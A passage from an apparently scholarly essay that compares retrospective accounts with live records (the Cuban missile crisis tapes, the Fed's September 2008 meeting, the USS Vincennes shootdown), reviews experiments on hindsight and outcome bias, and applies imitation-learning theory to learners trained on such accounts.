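The historian Matthew Hayes defends Robert Kennedy, arguing that he understood the crisis as more a political struggle than a military one, and that declassified private notes and the brothers' closeness support a fuller picture of his role. Stern replied on History News Network that none of this changes what Robert Kennedy repeatedly said on the tapes. The two historians are partly arguing about different things. The brothers could have influenced each other without leaving a trace on a recording of a meeting,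 and the evening visit to Dobrynin shows that Robert Kennedy did some of his work elsewhere. This helps his reputation, but it doesn't make his memoir a reliable account of the meetings.

Corrections spread slowly. Robert Caro's 2012 volume on Lyndon Johnson still contains much of the older story, as Stern complains in History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*. A pretraining corpus probably includes many more retellings of that story than copies of the transcript.

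Transcripts also contain errors. The foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that every written transcript is an imperfect abstract of a conversation. For example, George Ball of the State Department is ready with a report from the ambassador to NATO in Bundy's version, but has read the ambassador's reports in a later transcript, *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*.

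The official note-taker left out far more. In a John F. Kennedy Library summary of the same meeting, the President suggests talking to the Turks and pointing out their great peril. On the tape he is less direct. He worries that the Turks will issue a statement of their own, insists that work on the Cuban sites must stop, and then says the Turks ought to think a little. Tidying the conversation into minutes was enough to remove these hesitations, even without hindsight.

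### The Federal Reserve, 16 September 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets short-term interest rates in the United States, met the next morning and voted unanimously to keep its target rate at 2%. Credit markets then seized up, and on 8 October the Federal Reserve cut the rate by half a percentage point in coordination with other central banks. The September decision to keep the rate at 2% has looked bad ever since.

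Most of the papers on the table were written before the bankruptcy. The staff's options paper, the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), is dated 11 September, and the staff forecast was about as old. The forecast was for weak growth over the rest of the year and a gradual recovery after that. The latest official estimate put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.3%, which statisticians later revised down. Consumer prices had risen 5.4% in a year. Only the market report was up to date. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008) include bank share prices up to Monday.

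The chairman, Ben Bernanke, apologised for starting late. According to the transcript, reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, he said that Timothy Geithner, the committee's vice chairman, was absent because of growing concern about the insurance company AIG.

Committee members feared both a slump and inflation. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed wanted to wait and see what effect, if any, Lehman's failure would have on the economy. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City urged his colleagues to look past the immediate crisis to inflation. Eric Rosengren of Boston expected financial firms to shrink their lending sharply and wanted a quarter-point cut, but the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) list him among the participants who were not committee members that year, so he had no vote. Bernanke thought a cut would be a big step and would send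 a strong signal about the economy. He worried about the dollar and commodity prices, and he wanted to be more certain before cutting.

The Federal Reserve had also cut the rate sharply from 5.25% over the previous year. Its *FOMC statement* (2008) told the public that these cuts, together with measures to keep markets supplied with cash, should help growth over time.

Besides the interest rate, participants at the meeting discussed lending dollars to foreign central banks. In a passage quoted on a University of Puget Sound blog, one of them asked whether a large fixed amount or an open limit would work better. That evening the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion loan to AIG. Anyone who reads only about the interest rate will conclude that officials did nothing on 16 September, when they were using other tools.

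#### How people judged it later

In his memoir, *The Courage to Act* (2015), Bernanke calls the decision a mistake in retrospect and explains that many at the meeting wanted to wait until they knew what effects Lehman's failure would have. Both statements fit the transcript. Bernanke also makes clear when he is judging in hindsight, which Robert Kennedy did not reliably do.

Journalists were less careful when the transcripts came out in 2014. Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014), for instance, describes a crisis that policymakers were "late to recognize". Other writers noticed how often the committee talked about inflation. Prices were up 5.4%, so this was an ordinary topic for a central bank, and it looks foolish mainly because prices soon fell.

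But some of the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Rosengren was working from the same papers and favoured a cut for a reason that turned out to be right. A fair judge could have said that afternoon that the majority had given too little weight to a danger their colleague had described. That doesn't settle whether a quarter-point cut would have made any difference.

The Federal Reserve's documents allow a cleaner comparison, because the same institution described Lehman's bankruptcy at two dates. According to the notice accompanying *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee, September 16, 2008* (2008), the minutes describe conditions based solely on information available at the time of the meeting. They came out on 7 October, by which time everyone at the Federal Reserve knew much more, so the staff were following an explicit rule against hindsight. At the September meeting, Lehman was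 one worry among several. In the minutes for the late October meeting, it heads a list of adverse developments, and the writers trace further damage to losses on Lehman.

Some of that change reflects what people learned, since Lehman's failure did cause further losses. But readers go wrong when they treat the October account as what people thought on 16 September, and language models may make the same mistake when researchers prompt them with a date in September 2008.

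### The USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes crew believed they had fired at an F-14 fighter.

The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code throughout the flight, as well as the buttons operators pressed at their consoles. A transponder is a radio device that answers radar queries with a code. Any aircraft may use Mode III codes, while Mode II codes are military. A Navy team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the recordings with the crew's testimony in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight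 655* (1988).

| Moment | Ship's recording | What a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles from the ship | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Final minute before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 throughout | Mode II, 1100, a code that Iranian F-14s had used |

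The officer coordinating air defence remembered a height of about 9,000 feet and a speed of 360 to 380 knots, which matched the recorded data. At 25 and 22 miles, crewmen remembered the plane as higher than it was, while the later errors put it too low.

The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but the range setting on his receiver did not follow the plane automatically and stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He reported a possible F-14, and others repeated it. About a minute later an officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

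The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, kept calling out that the plane was descending and speeding up, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was already convinced he was watching an attack and, under stress, fitted the evidence to it. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as a mix-up between range and altitude. Three other crewmen supported the coordinator, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached their view independently.

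One error seems to come from memory alone. A supervisor recalled that the plane was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The recording shows it at that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell toward the water. He apparently remembered a real reading but placed it at an earlier, more important moment.

Another detail in the Navy's timeline may bear on the speed some crewmen remembered for the airliner. The airliner's track number was first 4474, and the ship then changed it to 4131. A British warship briefly used 4474 for a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the remembered speed. Fogarty concluded that there was no confusion between tracks, and the five-second selection is weak evidence against his conclusion.

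#### What the recording lacks

A historian with only the recording would find an airliner climbing normally inside its assigned corridor and a ship's captain who destroyed it for no visible reason. The reasons come from the testimony. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. American commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The plane was flying towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio challenges. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake, killing 37 sailors. Rogers made his decision about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of the threat. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on what his crew told him.

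The after-action investigation was written when everyone knew the outcome, but it preserves far more of the decision context than the live data do. The most important fact about the decision was a false belief, which no sensor recorded. The officer who passed the altitude reports to Rogers explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Even the record of button presses makes sense only with testimony. One operator pressed the same key more than twenty times because a colleague had not completed the authorisation for the missiles, and the log shows each press but not why the colleague delayed.

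The investigation, however, cannot establish what the crew believed from second to second. Fogarty's evidence for conversations on the ship's internal circuits was mainly what people remembered days later. Readers therefore cannot separate what the crew misperceived before the launch from what they misremembered afterwards.

The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about its importance. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the computer's data had been his only source.

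The ship's messages on the day were also wrong. More than nine hours after the shooting, when headquarters already knew that an Iran Air flight was overdue, the Vincennes sent a report repeating the 7,800 feet, the descent and the F-14 code. Crowe's first public statement contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The later investigation corrected all of these errors.

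The Navy's investigation cleared Rogers, and Crowe blamed Iran for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Critics say the Navy left out the larger question of how the Vincennes came to be in a position where its captain had less than four minutes to decide. Second-by-second data about the airliner can't settle that question. Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft on his own ship's equipment and judged it no threat. He argued in 1989 that the shooting was the climax of Rogers's aggressiveness over the preceding weeks. In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC News reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters, and Crowe confirmed it.

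### Sorting the differences

The previous cases can be sorted by the three defects of retrospective text (knowledge of the outcome, selection and missing process), but several of the differences between the accounts fit none of them.

| Difference | Most likely defect |
|---|---|
| In *Thirteen Days*, the U-2's loss comes before the President's decision and so looks like its cause | Knowledge of the outcome |
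| Lehman's failure, one worry among several in September, becomes the event that explains the autumn | Knowledge of the outcome, plus real learning |
| A crewman moves the height of the falling wreck to an earlier moment | Knowledge of what came later |
| An idea that several advisers shared becomes Robert Kennedy's | Selection |
| People remember the unchanged interest rate and forget the dollar lending | Selection |
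| Doubts about the Saturday letter and the missing plane disappear | Missing process |
| The note-taker turns the President's circling into a clear suggestion | Missing process, without hindsight |
| Sorensen conceals the promise about Turkey | None: deliberate secrecy |
| The Vincennes reports a descending F-14 | None: an error at the time |

The three cases support the premise, since all of them contain losses of the kind it predicts. But a developer training a model on emergencies could not simply replace every retrospective account with a live record. The model would either wrongly learn that Flight 655 was diving, or learn the accurate altitudes without learning why Rogers fired. The most instructive document on the Vincennes sets the recording and the testimony side by side, with times attached.

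### How far three cases go

All three emergencies are American, and the people in them were senior officials or a trained naval crew. Few governments have recorded their leaders during a crisis and published the recordings. This comparison has nothing similar from a village clinic in an epidemic, or from the Soviet and Iranian sides of these events. Washington's record is also incomplete, since the State Department's *October 27, 1962* lists only notes taken from transcripts for the Joint Chiefs' own meetings that day.

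Some of the speakers also knew they were being recorded. President Kennedy controlled the recording system, so he could speak for the record while most of his advisers could not. Federal Reserve officials have known since 1993 that the public will eventually read their transcripts, which gives them a reason to prepare their remarks and avoid looking foolish. The crew of the Vincennes had no time to tailor their words to an audience during the emergency, but the investigators who later questioned them could recommend discipline.

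These cases also cannot show how often memoirs and reports are wrong, because historians tend to compare an account with a recording when they suspect a discrepancy or when the event was a disaster. A memoir that matched the recording would attract little attention.

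## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes human judgement

Comparing a memoir with a recording can show that they differ, but not why. Robert Kennedy knew how the missile crisis had ended, and he also had a reputation and a secret to protect. Psychologists can isolate the effect of knowing the outcome by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one group what happened next.

### One war with four endings

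The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct test in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words from a history book on Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. There were only some 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks.

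One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Britain won the war, so three of these four groups read a false ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

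Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two psychotherapy patients, and ran two of the cases twice, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. On average, reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

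These answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because an outcome can be informative. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth war, their record improves from two in four to three in five, and the judge is right to rate their chances higher.

The second experiment removed this excuse. Fischhoff gave another 80 students the cases with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The correct answer was now what uninformed students had said. The informed students still overshot it by 9.2 points on average, and in 13 of 16 comparisons. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and they overshot by 8.7 points.

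The Gurkha war is the best-known case, but it is weak evidence for the second experiment. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each group assigned to each ending.

| Ending | First experiment: not told | First experiment: told it happened | Second experiment: comparison group, not told | Second experiment: told, asked to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
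| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

In the second experiment, only the figure for the last ending changed much, so the average of 9.2 points comes mainly from the other three cases. Fischhoff saw no explanation except sampling error. That is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people, but it also means no single figure in the table is very reliable.

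#### From judging to writing

Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant participants considered particular facts. Fischhoff asked them to rate each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale for its relevance to the outcome. Students who had read of a British victory gave the officers' hard-won caution an average of 5.78, compared with 4.28 from those who knew no outcome and 4.11 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory. In the second experiment, students told to ignore the British victory believed they would have seen the importance of this fact anyway. The relevance ratings matter more than the probabilities to anyone who writes about crises, because a historian or the writer of an after-action report has to make a similar judgement about every fact that might go into the text.

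Another study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, was closer to what happens in a memoir. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their predictions. Although they had no reputation to defend, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

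Fischhoff favours the explanation that people immediately fit the outcome together with everything else they know, which changes what the earlier facts mean to them. He also suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit doesn't notice where a person coming from the entrance would get lost. Later research has found hindsight bias in written work, including Wikipedia articles, as well as in questionnaire answers.

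#### Replications

Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), the largest recent repetition of Fischhoff's work, supports his findings. It repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). If the answers follow a bell curve, then at *d* = 0.60 the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't.

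A Brazilian team closely repeated the same experiment with 431 people and got a different result. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference between hindsight and foresight in the planned comparisons, and an effect of only *d* = 0.12 when the team combined all the comparisons. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint, so it's unclear how firmly the data exclude zero.

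FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Its summary of the second failure, a 2024 work by Pinto, closely resembles the Brazilian abstract, so both may describe the same data. The bias probably exists, but its size seems to vary widely with the participants or the materials.

### Judging the decision as well as the odds

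Hindsight bias affects people's estimates of how probable an outcome looked beforehand. Someone who estimates that probability correctly could still judge the decision-maker unfairly because of the outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey isolated this second error by stating the probabilities, so that knowing the outcome could not change them.

One experiment included a case in which a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the medical cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated both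 versions, and many repeated an earlier answer they remembered, which probably made the effect smaller.

Medical cases leave some doubt, because a reader may suspect that the physician knew something more. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles, which participants were told to imagine were decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble was worth $240 on average, so choosing it was reasonable. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The result of a fair spin gives no information about how well someone thought beforehand, so these differences are clear evidence of outcome bias.

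Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people, who each read only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient himself made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). These effects are large, but they come from a single story. Every version included an outcome, so the study can't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

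Participants in the original study and the replication disagreed about whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven thought outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people took that view, and most of the others thought outcomes did matter. The 44 still rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones (1.71 against 0.96), so they failed to follow their own standard. The majority may have had a different idea of what makes a decision good.

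#### Anaesthesiologists and identical care

Experienced doctors show the effect too, not just students and online volunteers. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases that had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent harm, and vice versa. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care.

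When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. The outcome made a statistically significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The cases came from a larger study of malpractice claims. That study relied on independent reviewers to identify causes and substandard care, so its leaders wanted to know how biased the reviewers were, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. The 31-point drop is probably too large to be entirely reasonable inference, though some of it could be, since a short case summary leaves things out and a permanent injury might suggest that a problem went unnoticed for longer.

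Knowing the outcome doesn't always change doctors' judgement much. In a survey about malpractice cases, changing the patient's symptoms substantially affected several hundred community physicians' views on whether the patient should have seen a specialist, but changing the outcome hardly did.

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

One accident investigation directly tested the effect of foreknowledge. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The investigation examined whether he could have reached a runway instead.

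The National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report describes 20 attempts in an Airbus engineering simulator to land at an airport after the loss of thrust. The pilots had a full briefing on the manoeuvre beforehand. Investigators discarded five attempts because of poor data or simulator faults. In 8 of the remaining 15, the pilot turned towards an airport immediately after the loss of thrust and landed successfully.

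| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia's runway 13, the runway with the best record of the three, and the landing failed.

The delay represents the time a crew needs to recognise what has happened and decide what to do. The pilots in the simulator knew that both engines were about to fail and would not recover. Sullenberger and his first officer had to discover this, try to restart the engines and judge how far the aircraft could glide. About a minute passed before Sullenberger told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson, so a 35-second delay was not generous. The pilots who turned immediately already knew the facts, so their flights show what the aircraft could have done but not what its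 crew could have chosen.

A single delayed run is weak evidence, but the decision to land in the river can be justified without it. The simulator pilots knew about the emergency in advance and still failed in 7 of 15 attempts, and a real failure could have brought the aircraft down in a crowded city. The Board concluded that ditching offered the best chance of survival. Because everyone lived, outcome bias would have led people to approve of Sullenberger's decision anyway. The simulations are better support for it, because their results would have been the same if people had died in the river.

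### Signals among other signals

Few investigators can rerun an accident with a delay added. They usually have to start from the disaster and work back to the warnings, whereas the people involved had to judge the warnings without knowing what would follow. If the invented water works had a real leak, an investigator would find the alarm that came before it, but the duty engineer would have had to judge that alarm when nearly all the others had been false.

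The classic study of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she writes that a signal is always clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers had translated the message by October. Today it reads like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle.

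Wohlstetter's book influenced the experiments. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, Fischhoff credits her with showing in detail how the bias led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, for missing signals that were buried in noise. But her argument doesn't excuse every missed warning. The request about Pearl Harbor was for the ships' positions within the harbour, and critics have argued that such an unusual request should have stood out.

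Accident researchers have turned the same idea into advice. David Woods and colleagues, quoted in a commentary printed with the 2003 reprint of Fischhoff's paper, warn that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the problem that practitioners faced. The reviewers may miss the uncertainties, the competing demands on attention and the situations in which every option carried a penalty. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and author of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, advises investigators to reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it as it developed, and to explain why their actions made sense to them at the time.

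Deciding which information would have stood out at the time is itself a judgement made in hindsight, as the commentary points out. Dekker's approach could also make every decision look acceptable if taken too far. One safeguard is to look for someone who had the same information and reached a different conclusion before the outcome was known. Eric Rosengren's argument for a rate cut in September 2008 is evidence of this kind against the Federal Reserve's majority. The failed landings in the simulator can't be used this way against Sullenberger.

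### How far people can correct for it

Asking people to ignore an outcome seems to do little. In Fischhoff's second experiment, which tried this, the average shift was 9.2 points instead of 10.8. Payment may not help either. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which people struggled to simulate ignorance even with an incentive.

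Thinking about other outcomes works better. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who had just learned the result of a scientific experiment tended to overrate how likely that result was to recur. The effect shrank when participants had to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. Chen and colleagues replicated the basic effect with 608 people and an average *d* of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of many alternatives found it difficult, and that this difficulty made the actual outcome seem more inevitable.

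Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people relied less on the outcome after the researchers drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions. This suggests that after-action reports could reduce outcome bias in their readers by giving the reasons for a decision before revealing how it ended.

The form of the question also seems to matter. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first estimated its probability from a hindsight perspective, averaging 58.85%. When they were then asked for a foresight estimate, their average fell to 49.22%. The reduction was as large as the usual hindsight effect, so at least on average they could discount what they knew. But they had the advantage of answering both questions in succession, whereas historians normally write only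 the hindsight version. Their lower estimates also don't prove that they had recovered the doubts and competing explanations of someone who didn't know the outcome.

There is also evidence that hindsight bias is several different effects. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that after learning the outcome, people rated it as less foreseeable (by 12.6 points) and less inevitable (by 8.5) than before, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Yet their memory of what they had expected still moved 7.2 points towards the outcome. An author could therefore describe a crisis as a surprise and still misreport what people had thought beforehand.

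### When the outcome is worth knowing

Some of this bias may be a by-product of learning. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues, which is the basis for *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated values for a set of objects and were then taught some of the correct ones. Their memories of their first estimates shifted towards the correct values, and their estimates for new objects improved. A person who never let outcomes change their beliefs would have no hindsight bias, but would also learn nothing from experience. The harm comes from losing track of the earlier belief. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this as a form of overconfidence, which in the extreme could lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

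Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome can also be fair evidence about a single decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has been lost can sensibly suspect that somebody decided badly. The judge should ignore the outcome only when he or she has all the information the decision-maker had, as in the roulette gambles.

By that standard, a reader who has only the water company's review can reasonably treat the eleven hospital cases as some evidence that the engineer was slow. The same reader would have far less reason to do so after reading her log. An account that leaves out the decision context therefore makes it more reasonable for readers to judge by outcome, even if the writer had the log and knew better.

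## What theory predicts for a learner trained on accounts written afterwards

A person who reads only the water company's review can suspect that it leaves something out, but a program that learns by copying recorded actions won't allow for omissions unless its designers build that in. Researchers in *imitation learning*, the branch of machine learning that trains programs on examples of someone else's behaviour, have worked out what goes wrong when the person being copied knew more than the learner does. They were mostly thinking of robots and self-driving cars, but their mathematics also applies to histories, provided one keeps track of who knew what.

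### The formal model

Let *θ* be the hidden state of the world, such as whether chlorine is really leaking, *x* the information the decision-maker has, and *a* an action. The duty engineer has to choose *a* using only *x*. An author writing a year later also knows *θ*, and may praise the action that fitted it. The praised action then follows a rule π(*a* | *x*, *θ*), which the engineer could not have used.

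Suppose a learner sees only *x* and copies each action as often as the accounts show it. Its behaviour is then an average over the states it cannot see:

π_copy(*a* | *x*) = Σ_θ P(*θ* | *x*) π(*a* | *x*, *θ*)

A learner trained on accounts written afterwards takes each action with the probability that the facts will turn out to favour it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a student imitating a better-informed teacher averages out the teacher's private information in this way and can end up acting at random. The hidden state is a latent confounder because it influenced both the praised action and the outcome.

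An honest account can also omit a confounder, such as the two false alarms missing from the water company's review. The same equation applies, with the omitted fact in place of *θ*. Adding the missing facts would fix this problem, but an author who grades decisions by their outcome can include every detail and still mislead the learner.

### An alarm that someone could check

Suppose a threat is real with probability 0.2. Evacuating carries a loss of 10. Staying put carries no loss if the threat is false and a loss of 100 if it is real. Checking first adds a loss of 2 and reveals whether the threat is real. Writers who know the outcome praise whichever action fitted the facts, so their accounts show evacuation in 20% of cases and staying put in 80%. The accounts never show a check, because a writer who already knows whether the threat was real has no reason to include one.

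| Strategy | Cost if real | Cost if false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then act on the result | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Always evacuate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy the accounts' frequencies | 82 | 2 | 18 |
| Always hold | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The copying learner evacuates one time in five regardless of the facts, so it usually holds when the threat is real. It does worse than always evacuating. If it took the most common action every time, it would always hold, with an average loss of 20. More accounts would not help, since they would only give more exact estimates of the same frequencies. The standard used in the accounts has an average loss of just 2, but nobody could have met it without knowing, at no added loss, whether the threat was real.

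*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyses a puzzle with the same structure. One of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening first carries a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows this opens the door with the gold and never listens. An agent that copies the expert's choices averages −45, while one that listens first gets 9, ignoring a small discount for delay.

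Their remedy is to infer what the expert wanted from the expert's actions, then plan for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. The designers must supply a simulator for the agent to practise in and an estimate of the penalty for listening, which no demonstration contains. In the alarm example, a learner would infer from the accounts how bad a missed threat is compared with an evacuation, then calculate that any check with a penalty below 8 is worth making.

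The assumption that accounts never show a check is extreme. President Kennedy kept asking whether anyone could be sure that the U-2 had been shot down, and many histories of the missile crisis describe the search for information at length. If some accounts include the check, a copying learner will sometimes check too. But with the losses assumed here, copying would do better than always evacuating only if more than four in seven accounts included the check.

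### When a model mistakes its own choice for evidence

A crisis usually requires several decisions in a row, which creates another problem that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion. The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

1. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. This happens many times, with the prize equally often in each box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew beforehand.
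2. The model becomes an excellent predictor. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert always knew.
3. Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no information, so it picks box 1 at random.
4. The model's choice becomes part of the record from which it makes its next prediction. In all its training data, an open box 1 meant a prize in box 1, so it again predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is one half.

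Unlike the expert's choice, the model's own choice carries no information about the prize. An agent should learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. In the notation of causal inference, the model has used P(*θ* | *a*), the probability of the hidden state given that someone took action *a*. It should have used P(*θ* | do(*a*)), where "do" marks an action that the model imposed without knowing *θ*. For the boxes, P(*θ* | do(*a*)) is the original one half.

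The error can persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three runs of 20 plays by an imitator that treats its own choices as evidence of which machine is best. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs. In one of those two, it played the same wrong machine 19 times, although it won only 5 of its 20 plays.

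This happens because choosing a machine multiplies the imitator's odds that it is the best by six (0.6/0.1), while losing on it divides them by only three (0.75/0.25). Each losing play therefore doubles those odds. When Ortega and colleagues corrected the calculation, the imitator tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

The same thing can happen with the alarm. Suppose the accounts are slightly less tidy, with evacuation in 95% of real threats and 5% of false ones, and an agent has just decided to hold. If it takes that decision as evidence, its probability of a real threat falls from 20% to 1.3%. Then a caller reports burning eyes, which is five times as likely if the threat is real. An agent that correctly ignores its own decision moves from 20% to 56%, while the deluded agent only reaches about 6%. If there is no time left to check, evacuating is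 worthwhile when the probability of a real threat is above 10%, so the first agent evacuates. The second stays put, which may look like stubbornness but results from the single error of treating its own decision as evidence.

#### When no delusion arises

According to Ortega and colleagues, an agent can safely treat its own actions as evidence if there is no latent confounder, meaning that the record includes everything that influenced both the expert's actions and the results. The harm is also negligible when the observations reveal the hidden state well enough. An agent with a reliable gas detector therefore has little risk of delusion, but emergencies in which two sensors disagree are more difficult.

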